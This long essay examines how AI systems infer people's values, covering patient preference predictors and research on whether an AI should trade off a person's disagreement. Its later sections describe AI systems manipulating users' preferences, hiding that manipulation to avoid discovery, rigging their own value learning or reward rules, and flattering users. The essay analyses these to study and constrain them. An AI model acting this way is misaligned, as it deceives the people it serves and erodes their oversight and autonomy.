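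The strivings Tempo inferred were often flattering. It described one participant as "asserting creative and technical agency through independent game development", a description few game developers would reject. It inferred that another was seeking a sense of purpose by mentoring others and helping his country develop. The values cards had titles such as "Honest Exchange" and "Embodied Authenticity", which are also hard to reject. As with the switched photographs, if people also approve most inaccurate descriptions, their approval is weak evidence of accuracy and a rejection can be much more informative.

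To measure this, researchers could mix in strivings inferred for other people and see how many a participant accepts. Sapkota and colleagues compared three versions of their system, but all three used the participant's own screenshots. Without the twelve questions, participants rated 79 per cent of strivings positively for accuracy and 73 per cent for reflecting their priorities. With the questions, accuracy barely changed, at 80 per cent, but the figure for priorities rose to 87 per cent. The extra context may have helped the model understand what people cared about. It may also have led the model to repeat their view of themselves, and one participant did complain that, because of her answers, the system read too much into ordinary actions when it inferred some strivings.

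High approval of the values cards could mean that the interview found values people already held, or that it influenced their answers. People who began with a slogan such as "Abortion is murder" felt as well represented as everyone else, which Klingefjord and colleagues take as a sign that the interview reaches the personal values beneath an ideology. But repeated polite questions about what someone pays attention to may also lead them to a milder statement than they would have offered on their own. In a later step, participants read a story written by the language model and then judged whether one value was wiser than another. The researchers acknowledge that they don't yet know how far a convincing story can sway people.

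Talking to an AI can also change the values it is trying to infer. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) is a preregistered study of 200 adults. Some discussed a dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini before writing advice about it, while others read a fixed text written by an AI. Everyone answered a questionnaire about their values before, just after and again later. The study reports that talking to the AI temporarily shifted people's priorities towards personal concerns. If a user approves a description of their values at the end of a long chat about those values, the assistant should ask again another day.

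### What users can see and delete

Assistants in everyday use seldom show users a chart of their values. Users can usually inspect the assistant's memory instead, which is a list of facts it has saved from earlier conversations. ChatGPT lets users read and delete saved memories, turn the feature off, or use a temporary chat. But Monteiro and colleagues distinguish these memories from inferences. If Ruth deleted the memory that she turned down a job, the assistant could still infer from her other messages that she is cautious. The list may have no entry for "puts security first", so she may have nothing to correct.

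*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) found that ChatGPT had created 96 per cent of the memory entries studied without any detected request from the user. In *Biased or Personalized?* (2026), only 12 of 20 participants were familiar with features such as memory and temporary chat. The 14 who had saved memories to review generally found them accurate, though some entries were out of date or came from a single conversation that the person didn't consider meaningful. These participants were more concerned about privacy and whether the system should have kept the information than about accuracy.

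Deletion can also improve the evidence an assistant gets. In *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026), 116 participants, about a third, said that privacy controls, particularly deletion, allow people to be more honest with a chatbot. If a person knows that an assistant may keep every complaint about her job as a lasting fact about her, she has a reason to complain less, and the assistant then has less evidence of what she wants.

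### What developers tell their models to do

AI companies also publish guidance on how their models should treat what a user seems to want. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic intends its Claude models to behave, and the company uses it to train them. Under this guidance, Claude should consider the goals behind a request as well as the request itself, but it shouldn't assume too much about what a person "really" wants, and it should ask when the request is truly ambiguous. Claude should also respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives. For example, if a user wants to fix a bug in a way that Claude thinks is wrong, Claude can voice its concern but should still try to do it the user's way.

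OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. *Our approach to the Model Spec* says models should follow a chain of command, which includes the Spec and instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, instead of pursuing the good of humanity on their own initiative. The company cites human autonomy as a reason and doesn't want to settle moral questions for everyone. An earlier post, *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, says models should try to understand a user's goals and give critical feedback, but shouldn't steer the user with an agenda.

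Under either company's guidance, an assistant that thought Ruth was wrong about herself could tell her so, but should then help her find the job she says she wants. I think this is sensible, because it lets the assistant doubt her account without acting against it. But the companies' models don't always behave as intended.

### Giving way and insisting

An assistant can fail by accepting every correction. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback from users. Such agreement can affect people's decisions. *Understanding Fortunetelling with Large Language Models in China* (2026) found that asking chatbots to tell their fortunes mostly strengthened people's existing inclinations. One user put off resigning from a job because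 the output matched worries they already had. If Ruth is a frightened careerist, an assistant that echoed her fear would keep her where she is.

Tempo's rule that the model may never alter an edited striving carries a similar risk. If Ruth renamed "keeping a secure job" as "building a career", the system would have to fit everything she did afterwards around that label, even if she turned down ten more offers. The rule protects her from software that keeps bringing back a claim she has rejected, but it also prevents the system from pointing out later that her choices don't fit the label. The assistant could keep her statement and its own estimate as separate records, act on her statement, and show her the difference if she asked. The estimate might be worth having, since one participant said that a version of Tempo that hadn't seen his account of himself used words he would never have chosen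 but should consider using in future.

The assistant can also make the opposite mistake and insist on its own reading. Participants in *Before Bringing It Up* described AI companions that kept using old information. One participant role-played a student whose grades improved over two years, but the AI went back to treating the character as a weak student. Another wanted a passing mood remembered for a week at most, if at all. Participants also resisted broad conclusions drawn from a few remarks. An assistant that insisted on its reading of Ruth might keep hiding vacancies at young companies long after she had told it to stop.

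An AI can also insist on its inferences by discrediting a person's objections in advance. In one message that Yun and colleagues published, the chatbot, Day, told a participant that they had become so good at reading what everyone else wanted that they had lost touch with their own preferences. This may have been perceptive, but anyone who accepts it has less reason to trust their own objection to the chatbot's next inference.

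## Patients who object to having their treatment choices predicted

Unlike the people in those studies, a patient in a coma can't read what an AI has inferred about her and respond to it. If she objects to software working out what she wants, she has to say so in advance.

When a patient can't make medical decisions, a surrogate, usually a relative, decides for her. In many countries the surrogate is supposed to make a substituted judgment, which means choosing what the patient would have chosen. Most patients don't leave written instructions, called an advance directive, and those who do often fail to foresee the situation they end up in. A patient preference predictor is software that estimates which treatment such a patient would choose. It is still largely a proposal, though researchers have tested an early version.

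### From similar patients to the patient's own emails

The idea goes back to 2007, when *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* described a database of other people's preferences. A doctor would enter the patient's characteristics and circumstances and might learn, for example, that 90 per cent of similar people would want a breathing tube. The surrogate could take this into account or, more radically, the prediction could replace the surrogate.

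Rid and Wendler (2014), in *Treatment Decision Making for Incapacitated Patients*, designed the survey that this population version would need. A representative sample of adults would answer between 110 and 130 questions, beginning with their age, income, religion, health and attitude to death. They would then say whether they would want treatment in a series of imagined cases. Because people's answers depend heavily on how burdensome the treatment is and what state it would leave them in, each case would specify the patient's mental condition beforehand, the burden of treatment, and the likelihood and duration of each outcome. A statistical model would link the answers to the respondents' characteristics. It could then estimate what a 57-year-old woman with a college education would want if she were unconscious after a head injury, with less than a 1 per cent chance of being able to reason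 and communicate again. Rid and Wendler would use the model only when nobody knows what the patient wanted and it is unclear which treatment is best for her.

The personalised version uses data about the patient herself. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposes fine-tuning a language model (training it further) on text by or about one person, such as her emails, health records, conversations with doctors and answers to questionnaires. Developers could train the model on her medical records more times than on, say, her purchases, so that the records influence it more. The paper's example is a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state, whose husband and parents disagree about what she would have wanted. The population version might show that most young women like her would refuse tube feeding,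 while her own writing might suggest that she would accept it.

Earp and colleagues also want the software to estimate how strongly a patient held her preferences and how she would want others to make the decision. It might therefore predict, correctly, that she would object to being predicted. She would be objecting to the method and not claiming that the answer is wrong, so this doesn't create the kind of paradox that v12 produced. But by the time the software predicts her objection, it has already done what she objects to. To avoid that, someone has to ask her while she can still answer.

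### How accurate the predictions are

Relatives are the obvious standard of comparison. Researchers test them by giving a healthy person a hypothetical medical case and asking a relative to guess that person's answer. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (2026) cites a systematic review in which surrogates were wrong about a third of the time. Random guessing would be wrong half the time on a yes-or-no question, and Earp and colleagues describe surrogates as only slightly better than chance.

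*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) reports the first test of a predictor built with machine learning. The researchers trained models to predict whether each of 1,811 Swiss participants in a survey of health and ageing would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used only demographic data, a second used data that a hospital would probably have on file, and a third added more detailed information about the person's preferences. The researchers divided the participants into five groups and tested each model on people it hadn't learned from.

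| Who or what predicts | What researchers compared the prediction with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogates | Patients' answers to hypothetical cases, across many studies | Right about two thirds of the time |
| Machine-learning models | Swiss participants' wishes about resuscitation | Right up to 70.6 per cent of the time, and more often than participants' partners |
| Language models given long interviews | 1,052 people's answers to a general social survey | About 85 per cent as consistent with people's answers as the people themselves were two weeks later |

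The Swiss result is only slightly above the usual figure for surrogates, but the comparison with partners is fairer because it involves the same people and the same question. A very crude method would also be a useful comparison. If a hypothetical 65 per cent of participants wanted resuscitation, a program that answered yes for everyone would be right that often.

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) cite the interview study in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, a reply to their critics, and suggest that 85 per cent accuracy on medical questions would be much better than most relatives manage. But the study's 85 per cent is the language model's accuracy divided by the rate at which participants repeated their own earlier answers. If they repeated 80 per cent of them, another invented figure, the model would have matched only 68 per cent, about as many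 as relatives do. The study's questions weren't medical, and as of April 2026 nobody had formally tested the personalised language model that Earp and colleagues propose.

Starke and Jox, who later helped build the Swiss predictor, criticized Earp and colleagues, warning that a language model might fall back on the most common view in its original training data even after fine-tuning. A patient with unusual wishes would then have the majority's answer presented as her own. Earp and colleagues reply that developers can control how strongly the personal data influence the model, and that only experiments can show whether this works.

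No experiment can show directly what an unconscious patient would have wanted. Even if she recovers and can be asked, the illness may have changed her mind. Earp and colleagues suggest studying people who are about to lose their capacity to decide, and comparing what they say they want with predictions made from older data.

They also accept a critic's point that the tool should look for the treatment that fits the patient's deeper values, which may not be the one she would choose. A morbid fear of needles might have led her to refuse drugs she needed, and they don't think anyone should refuse the drugs for her because of that fear. This is sensible in the case of needles, but it makes the test less conclusive. If the tool is allowed to depart from what people would say, comparing its answers with what they say can't fully measure its success. Its defenders could also explain away a plain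 mistake as an insight into the patient's real values, so Berlin's warning about people who speak for the real self applies here.

### Who would refuse

Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues found only three studies of what patients, surrogates and doctors think of patient preference predictors (*Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*, 2025). The largest surveyed 1,169 patients, who imagined that a car accident had left them unable to decide. Of those who answered, 78.9 per cent wanted doctors to use a predictor and 15.2 per cent didn't.

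Most supporters wanted the tool to have a modest role. Fifty-four per cent of those who answered would give the prediction to their family and let the family decide. Eighteen per cent would have doctors follow it unless the family disagreed, and only 7 per cent would have doctors follow it even if the family disagreed. About one patient in six skipped the question. When the researchers first described the tool, opinion was much less favourable, and 45 per cent called it a bad idea. Before the later question, they mentioned that it might spare relatives stress and improve the patient's chance of getting the treatment she would want, which may have won some people over.

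Most of the people who refused and gave a reason said either that they were too individual for such a tool to predict or that their family already knew what they wanted. Several worried about stereotypes. One man wrote that being Hispanic, Catholic, gay and on a low income didn't mean he would want what other men who fit that description wanted. These people mainly expected the prediction to be wrong or unnecessary, so they seem to have been objecting in advance to its content more than to the process of making it.

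However, when the researchers asked patients to suppose that the predictor did improve their chance of getting the treatment they preferred, 13.7 per cent still didn't want their family to see the prediction. Refusal hardly fell, even though this assumption removed the most common reason for it. Some of these patients may not have believed that the tool could help, while others may have objected to being predicted but found it easier to write that they were unique. A hospital could tell the two groups apart by asking patients who refuse whether they would accept a predictor that had been right about them many times.

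The survey described only the population version, but patients may object to one version and not the other. A man who dislikes being treated as a typical member of his group might accept a model trained on his own writing, while someone else might tolerate statistics but hate the thought of software reading her emails.

Relatives have preferences about the process too. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had made decisions for a patient. Twenty-one supported the idea of a predictor. The other five wouldn't use one because they had based their decisions on the patient's best interests rather than on what the patient would have chosen. A common view was that surrogates should determine how decisions are made, rather than the patient's preferences. Surrogates also feared that hospitals would use predictions to deny expensive care. Doctors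 seem warier. *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients* presented German anaesthetists and internists with a description of such a program. Earp and colleagues report that these doctors were hesitant overall because they wanted explanations and feared that patients would lose their individuality.

Many patients assume that their relatives know what they want, so it is hard to tell from their support for family involvement how much they care about the process for its own sake. Earp and colleagues cite a finding that only 21.8 per cent of patients still gave priority to involving their family once they learned that relatives often don't know what patients want. These patients apparently value their family's part in the decision even if it makes the decision somewhat less accurate.

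### Whether a correct prediction is enough

*Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides substituted judgment into the factual question of what the patient would have decided and the moral claim that others should act on the answer. If the question has an answer and the claim is right, the case for a predictor is simple. Surrogates already try to choose as the patient would have, so a tool that helps them succeed more often helps them respect her.

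According to Earp and colleagues, Stephen John and Nathaniel Sharadin hold that accurately predicting a patient's choice isn't enough. On a strong version of this view, a surrogate should use only the reasons, values and evidence that the patient took into account, or would have. A woman deciding about a feeding tube might think about her children, her faith or her dread of dependence, but probably not about what most women of her age and education choose. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (2026) raises the same worry about population data.

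Fine-tuning a model on her writing partly answers this objection. But the critics add that a machine can't appreciate her reasons even if it has read them all. Earp and colleagues reply that nobody requires relatives to appreciate a patient's reasons. Suppose a man recently told his daughter that he would refuse a ventilator. She can report this correctly without understanding why, and few people would say that acting on her report fails to respect him. A language model might also identify evidence that relatives can assess, such as an old email in which he said he would never want to live like a friend's father who couldn't speak after a stroke.

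The reply succeeds against the demand for understanding, but it overlooks an advantage the daughter has. She is repeating a decision her father made, whereas the software would usually be predicting one he never made. The fair comparison is with a daughter who is also guessing. She may know him well enough to guess more accurately than any model could predict, but if that is why her guess counts as respect, it is hard to see why a more accurate prediction wouldn't count too.

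Jakob Mainz objects that people can have strong preferences about how others work out what they want, and that even a correct prediction may violate those preferences. A related proposal would exclude any information that the patient would reject as a basis for predicting her. Earp and colleagues largely concede the point. They would let people rule out particular sources (such as social media posts from ten years ago), supply better information, or decline the tool altogether. They describe declining as an exercise of self-determination.

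Many people will never say whether they want their treatment choices predicted. For them, Earp and colleagues list four options: ask a surrogate for consent, use only public information, go ahead without consent, or don't use the tool. They don't choose among these, saying only that hospitals should begin by following existing law and ethical standards. If the survey is a fair guide, using a predictor on everyone who had said nothing would go against the wishes of roughly one person in seven, while never using it would disappoint far more people. But we can't decide by numbers alone, because people who object to the predictor may mind its use much more than supporters would mind going without it.

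### A refusal in writing

Suppose Ruth's mother, Helen, has a severe stroke and can no longer swallow or communicate. Her doctors can feed her through a tube, but it isn't clear that this would be better for her than comfort care alone. Two years ago she put a letter in her medical file saying that no computer should be used to work out what treatment she would want. She wrote nothing about feeding tubes. The hospital's software runs before anyone reads the letter, and it predicts that she would want the tube.

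Ruth and her brother doubt that Helen would want the tube. From the way she used to talk about a neighbour's last years, they put the chance at 40 per cent. If the software is right 70 per cent of the time whatever the patient would have chosen, and uses different evidence from theirs, its prediction that she would want the tube raises the chance to 0.28/0.46, or 61 per cent. Taking the prediction into account would reverse their decision. These figures are invented, though 70 per cent is close to the Swiss result.

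Someone who thinks respect means only giving Helen the treatment she would have chosen should recommend the tube. John and Sharadin's objection would rule out a prediction based on her age and education even without the letter. The decision would then rest on what her children know of her reasons, which points to comfort care. Mainz's objection also supports comfort care, because her children should respect her preference not to be predicted, along with her other preferences. So does the right to decline prediction that Earp and colleagues propose. The surrogates who wanted to control how predictions are used might let Ruth and her brother choose whether to count the prediction. Those who went by the patient's best interests would ask only whether Helen would be better off with the tube, and might reach either answer.

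If Ruth and her brother obey the letter and don't run the software, they will refuse the tube, with a 60 per cent chance of doing what Helen would have chosen. If they ran it and followed its prediction whichever way it came out, the chance would be 70 per cent. By Helen's own values, giving up those ten percentage points is worth it if she would mind being predicted more than a tenth as much as getting the wrong treatment. The letter suggests that she might, unless she wrote it only because she thought such software was useless. In that case her objection depended on her own prediction about the software's accuracy, and her children might reasonably wonder whether she would still object to it. It would help if patients gave their reasons when they opted out.

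Following Helen's letter seems harder once her family has seen the prediction. Ruth and her brother now think she would probably have wanted the tube, and they can't forget what they have read. If they follow her letter, they will be choosing the treatment they believe she probably would not have chosen. Hospitals could avoid putting families in this position by checking for a refusal before running the software.

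Even so, they can obey Helen without deciding whether the prediction is true. Ruth's assistant had to work out what her "no" showed about her values before it could respond. But Helen's letter makes no claim about feeding tubes, so it doesn't rely on the first-person authority people have over their own values. She was deciding what others may do with her records, and that decision stands even if the software could predict her wishes better than she could.

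They can't leave the choice to her. An AI that annoyed Ruth by inferring how she weighed bacon against slimness could let her plan her own meals, but if nobody chooses for Helen, she goes without the tube, which is one of the two options. Her children will also have to infer a wish she never stated from what she said and did, which is much of what she forbade the computer to do. If she had written that nobody was to guess what she wanted, they would have had to ask what was best for her. Even that standard doesn't avoid guessing her wishes, since, as Refolo and colleagues point out, people often treat a person's preferences as strong evidence of what is good for her.

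A refusal is easier to carry out if the patient also states who should decide and what they may base the decision on. Earp and colleagues mention a proposal that could help some people do this. The software would draft an advance directive while the person is well, and she would correct and approve it. This would suit someone who objects to having no say in the prediction. But people readily approve plausible descriptions of themselves, so her approval might be weak evidence that the draft was right. Helen, who didn't want a computer to work out her wishes at all, would have refused the draft too.

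## The proposal to count disagreement as a cost and reduce it

Helen's letter forbids a procedure, and her children can obey it without asking how strongly she felt. The strength of a person's feeling does matter to Armstrong's suggestion that an AI could minimise disagreement and trade it off against the person's other values. An AI that took this suggestion literally would often minimise disagreement best by changing the person's mind.

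### What the formula compares

The earlier calculation subtracted a penalty for disagreement from the value of acting on each inferred reward. An AI can compare courses of action in the same way, giving each course *a* the score

V(*a*) − λD(*a*).

V(*a*) is how much the outcome of action *a* is worth to the person, and D(*a*) is how much she disagrees with the inference after the AI takes that action. The new term, λ, converts disagreement into the same units as V. If λ is 1, avoiding one point of disagreement is worth giving up one point of value.

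Suppose Ruth's assistant has to plan her year and has correctly inferred that she puts security first. It can tell her so plainly, spend a few evenings working out her priorities with her, or steer her into agreement, perhaps by showing her article after article about people who regretted changing jobs. All the figures for Ruth in this section are invented.

| Course | Outcome | Disagreement | Score, λ = 0.1 | Score, λ = 1 | Score, λ = 5 |
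|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announce the inference | 10 | 6 | 9.4 | 4 | −20 |
| Work it out with her | 9 | 2 | 8.8 | 7 | −1 |
| Steer her into agreement | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Working it out together lowers the outcome score by one point because it takes time and Ruth may settle on slightly different weights. It beats the announcement whenever λ is above 0.25. But steering beats both at every positive λ, because it has the best outcome and leaves no disagreement to subtract from its score.

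Armstrong's 2019 agenda implies that the person should set λ, since it has the AI combine a person's preferences using their own mental exchange rate between them. If Ruth would accept an outcome 3 points worse to escape the 6 points of disagreement, her λ is 0.5. But the assistant has to infer this number too, and Ruth can reject it like any other inference. An assistant able to steer her could also change how much she minds disagreeing.

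A developer who set λ for Ruth might set it too high, since contented users are good for business. Suppose the assistant could repeat Ruth's account of herself and act on it, which would give an outcome of 5 and no disagreement. This flattery would score higher than working things out with her once λ passed 2, even if steering were impossible.

The way the assistant measures D also matters. If it counts the times Ruth says no, it can lower the count by hiding the page where she reads its inferences. Measuring how much she minds would prevent this but not steering, because if the assistant steers Ruth successfully, she will sincerely agree.

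### Wanting to agree with the AI

Armstrong noticed this incentive in his 2018 post, which pairs v12, the rejection of whatever the resolution process Θ computes, with v11, {I want to agree with the reward that Θ computes}. He gives a case in which the AI can't satisfy v11 by computing more carefully, even though v11 seems easy to satisfy.

In his example, the AI predicts that one of a person's values is equally likely to have a weight of 0 or 10 in the future, so it reasonably uses 5. If the value is Ruth's wish to live abroad, she will come to care about it either not at all or a great deal, but her assistant will pursue it with moderate effort in both cases.

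Choosing a different weight wouldn't help, because if disagreement is the distance between the AI's weight and hers, every choice from 0 to 10 has an average distance of 5. The AI can reduce the disagreement by waiting to see which weight she ends up with, or by pushing her towards 5. Armstrong observes that v11 would motivate the AI to push her, though the AI might not always succeed and she might find this dubious.

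Waiting seems better, but then the AI must follow whichever weight emerges. If a person's wish to stay at home is easier to satisfy than a wish to live abroad, the AI gains by discouraging her from travelling. Armstrong says that an AI can grant a person's desire for moral growth if someone can define it. The difficulty arises when the person also wants the AI to follow the values that result.

### Steering people or letting them rebel

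In the 2019 agenda, Armstrong suggested that people help construct their utility functions. He added that if the designers were confident that the resulting function was pretty safe, they might want the AI to "subtly manipulate the human's preferences towards it". He seems to have had a gentler influence in mind than forcibly rewriting a person, which he expected her other preferences to stop the AI from doing.

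A reader asked why anyone would want this. Armstrong again pointed to people's inconsistent preferences and their likely refusal to let a machine define them. The reader proposed letting people have these rebellious moments and change the function if they thought they wanted to. Over time they might learn that being capricious with their AI served them poorly. If they discovered that the AI was manipulating them, though, they might rebel more and trust it less.

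The risk of discovery lowers the score for steering. Suppose Ruth would disagree at a strength of 12 if she found out. With λ at 1, steering scores less than working it out together once the chance of discovery exceeds one in four. But that risk also gives the assistant a reason to hide what it is doing, and a more capable assistant can hide it better.

I think the stronger objection is that Ruth's rejection may be correct. Steering scores 10 only if the inference is right. Suppose acting on a wrong inference would score −10, while working things out with her would expose the mistake and still score 7. Steering then has the lower expected score if the inference has more than a 15 per cent chance of being wrong. Steering would produce Ruth's agreement whether or not the inference was right, so confidence that the function is safe has to come from something else.

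The reader's proposal keeps her objections as evidence, but it works only when people can see what they lost by rebelling. Someone who overrules her assistant about breakfast can try its suggestion next week, but if Ruth turns down a job out of irritation, she may never learn what it would have been like.

### How changing a person can pay

An AI may gain from changing people even if its designers never told it to reduce disagreement. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model a person whose reward function depends on a cognitive state that includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI's actions can change that state. Anyone who wants the AI to maximise reward must then choose which version of the person's reward function it should use.

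In the main example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Under his original values, the first exposure scores −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then scores each later exposure at 100. If the AI adds up the rewards as Bob experiences them, the total is −100 after one exposure, zero after two and 100 after three. An AI that plans at least three steps ahead gets the highest total by converting him, although he would originally have wanted it never to show him such material.

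The same arithmetic applies to Ruth. Suppose steering her takes a year in which the assistant scores nothing, and afterwards it scores 10 a year instead of the 7 it would get from working with her. Working with her scores higher over three years, 21 to 20, but steering her scores higher over four, 30 to 28. Carroll and colleagues prove a general result for a simplified case with two possible reward functions, where a person who changes from the first to the second can't change back. If the AI can get a higher average reward after the change than it ever could without it, then over a long enough period its best plan is to change the person.

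Short planning periods aren't safe either. Clickbait attracts attention immediately but later reduces users' trust in the website, so a recommender that plans only one step ahead selects it, while one that plans further ahead might not. Carroll and colleagues therefore compare eight ways of choosing whose judgement should count, five of which are in the table.

| Who judges the AI's actions | Main weakness |
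|---|---|
| The person as she is at each moment | The AI gains by making her easier to satisfy |
| The person as she is at the end | If steering works, she approves of it |
| The person as she was at the start | The AI may hold her to values she would have outgrown |
| The person as she would have become without the AI | The AI can't help her improve on that path, and may still influence her badly |
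| Every version of her that could come about | Often the AI may do nothing at all |

Training chatbots on people's ratings of finished answers resembles the case in the second row, and Carroll and colleagues think this may help explain why chatbots flatter the people who rate them.

Using a person's initial values can still change that person, even though the third row looks like the natural protection for Ruth. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. Once he becomes one, he hates it. An AI serving his initial values would persuade him to become a poet and to keep writing poetry despite hating it.

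The last row is their own proposal, ParetoUD, where UD stands for "unambiguously desirable". The AI may follow a plan only if every version of the person that could come about rates it at least as highly as inaction. Among the permitted plans, it chooses one that can't be improved for any version without making it worse for another. Suppose Ruth as she is now and Ruth as she would be after steering both rate being left alone at 6 and working things out together at 7. The steered Ruth rates steering at 10, but the present Ruth rates it at only 2, which is below her 6 for being left alone, so ParetoUD forbids steering and permits working things out together.

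Suppose a friend could persuade Ruth that no software should ever discuss her values, and this third Ruth would give cooperation a 3. If she is one of the possible versions of Ruth, inaction is the only option left. ParetoUD gives every possible version a veto, however unlikely that version is, and Carroll and colleagues admit that in many settings it would permit nothing but inaction. Their model also has no explicit way to express a preference about being influenced, such as Ruth's wish that nobody tamper with her values. They suggest letting reward functions score the change from one set of values to another.

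### Learning that the AI cannot push

Another remedy is to stop the AI from affecting what it learns about a person's values. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, study an AI that learns its reward function while also trying to maximise it. They call the learning process unriggable if the AI's actions cannot change the reward function it expects to learn, averaged over the possible results. They call the process uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment, so that the AI's actions can help it discover the reward function but cannot change it.

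Their example is a child who will become a banker or a doctor, depending on what the parent they choose to ask says. The banker's reward function gives 10 for becoming a banker, while the doctor's gives only 1 for becoming a doctor, because rewards come more easily in banking.

| What the child knows | What choosing a parent does | Kind of learning |
|---|---|---|
| The mother will say banker, the father doctor | Settles the career | Riggable |
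| Each parent is equally likely to say either, independently | May change the career, but not the odds | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | Only reveals the career | Uninfluenceable |

In the first row, the child would ask the mother even if asking lost a point under both reward functions, since 9 is still more than 1. The child already knows what she will say and so learns nothing by asking. An assistant would be in the same position if it could choose whether to ask Ruth's cautious brother or her ambitious friend what she really wants.

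An AI can still exploit an unriggable learning process. In another example from Armstrong and colleagues, a coin decides whether an AI plays chess as white or black, and the AI normally gets its reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can reverse this rule so that it is rewarded for losing. White and black remain equally likely to be the side whose win is rewarded, so the process is unriggable. But the AI does best to reverse the rule, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

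They also ran simulations of the career example on a small grid, where the agent could collect money, collect a stethoscope, or visit a parent to learn which of the two it should want. In one version, the agent could predict that both parents would say doctor. Under its rule, however, the two careers counted as equally likely to be right until it asked. It avoided both parents and went for the money, which scored 4.9 by its own calculation and −0.1 by the reward function the parents would have given it. An assistant that is penalized whenever Ruth says no has a similar reason not to ask her.

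They propose making the AI pursue the reward function it would have learned under some default course of action. For example, its designers might tell it to maximise the reward that someone would have written in an envelope an hour from now if nobody had switched the AI on. The AI can still write its own note, but that note is no evidence of what the envelope would otherwise have contained. Ruth's assistant could likewise serve the values she would have declared at the end of the year if she had never used it. Steering her would then give it no information about those values.

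This way of protecting learning had come up in the discussion of Armstrong's *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process* (2016). Armstrong imagined a robot that may deliver to a person's home or office, but uses more energy to reach the office. If the designers define the right destination as whatever the person says when asked, the robot will force her to say "home" if it can. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied that this was a strange way to build it. In the usual Bayesian approach, the person's preferences exist before the robot acts, and what she says is only evidence of them. A forced answer would then be poor evidence, so the robot would gain nothing by forcing one.

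Christiano is right about a robot with a good model of how people speak under pressure. Armstrong answered that such models are hard to get, and that most proposals for learning values don't have this structure. In his example, an AI that assumes people are perfectly rational threatens someone with a gun until she says she is happy, and concludes that she enjoys being threatened. Christiano's approach also requires Ruth to have her preferences before the assistant acts. If she forms some of them while talking to it, the designers have to choose an earlier or hypothetical version of Ruth and use that version's preferences instead.

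This protection has other drawbacks. Nobody will ever hear what Ruth would have said without the assistant, so the assistant has to predict it. Designers must settle a lot in advance, including what counts as asking her. Armstrong and colleagues also expect that any process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. That includes the reader's proposal to let people change their utility functions whenever they rebel, and most ways of working out values together.

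Uninfluenceable learning doesn't fix the formula, either. Suppose the assistant knows Ruth's values perfectly and nothing it does can change which values it serves. If the formula still subtracts her disagreement, steering still scores 10 and cooperation 7, because the assistant can still affect what she says this year. It would choose cooperation only if her values included an objection to being steered worth more than 3 points, or if the designers separately forbade steering.

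### Limits that a good outcome can't buy off

Penalizing steering is less reliable than forbidding it. In the example, a penalty of 4 would be enough, because steering would then score 6 and cooperation 7. But if steering raised the outcome to 20, the AI would steer despite the penalty. A constraint would prevent this because it rules out steering no matter how good the outcome looks.

Kanwal and Tran (2026) propose constraints of this kind in *Constructive Alignment*. They think ParetoUD is too cautious and that AI will inevitably influence what people want, so they set limits on that influence. The AI tries to improve a person's estimated well-being but may use only plans that stay within the limits. One limit caps how much the person's values may differ from what they would have been under some baseline, both at each step and summed over all steps.

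Because the differences are added up, a single lasting change of mind counts against the budget every month. Suppose Ruth would have given security a weight of 0.7 without the assistant, and an early conversation leads her to settle on 0.65. This uses 0.05 of the budget each month, so a budget of 0.6 is gone after a year, even if she is glad she changed her mind. The limit on each step, which Kanwal and Tran present as a limit on speed, also restricts how far she can ever be from the baseline. If it were 0.04, she could never settle on 0.65, however slowly she got there.

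The formula also compares averages, so it misses manipulation that works equally in both directions. If the assistant were equally likely to push Ruth to 0.5 or to 0.9, her expected weight would still be 0.7, and the measured influence would be zero. The chess example has the same weakness. Comparing the whole range of likely results would catch this kind of manipulation.

Two of the proposal's other limits are relevant to steering. The person must not be too dissatisfied when she looks back at the end, and the AI must not increase the factual errors that shape what she wants. Steering Ruth would easily satisfy the first limit. The second should rule out the articles about regret, because they would give her a false idea of how often people regret a move. It might not rule out an assistant that sounded warmer whenever she praised her present job.

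Kanwal and Tran don't specify the baseline or how large the limits should be. For a teaching program, the right comparison might be a human tutor, since a pupil whose interests never changed would have learned little. For someone with an addiction, a baseline of no intervention could protect the preference she wants to lose. Choosing the baseline and limits requires judging which changes are good for people, and that judgment can't be derived from the mathematics.

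### Working out the values together

Kanwal and Tran draw on a large body of psychology suggesting that people form many preferences while choosing or answering questions. If so, Ruth may not have an exact weight for security before anyone asks. Settling on one with the assistant in conversation would then be part of how she forms it, and she would be left out if the assistant just announced a weight.

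This supports involving Ruth, but involving her makes her agreement harder to interpret. The same research finds that people often value an option more after choosing it, especially if their initial preference was weak. If Ruth disagrees less with weights she helped choose, they may suit her better, or she may value them more because she helped choose them. A clever assistant could consult her at length and in a friendly way, yet always end with the weights it started with.

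Developers could measure this by randomly giving users different first drafts. If people with similar histories reach similar weights whether their first draft says 0.4 or 0.9, they are probably drawing on something they brought to the conversation, but if their final weights stay close to the draft, the assistant is largely supplying the answer. It would also help to tell Ruth what the assistant has inferred and how it chooses its questions, because influence that works only while she is unaware of it is more like the articles about regret than like cooperation.

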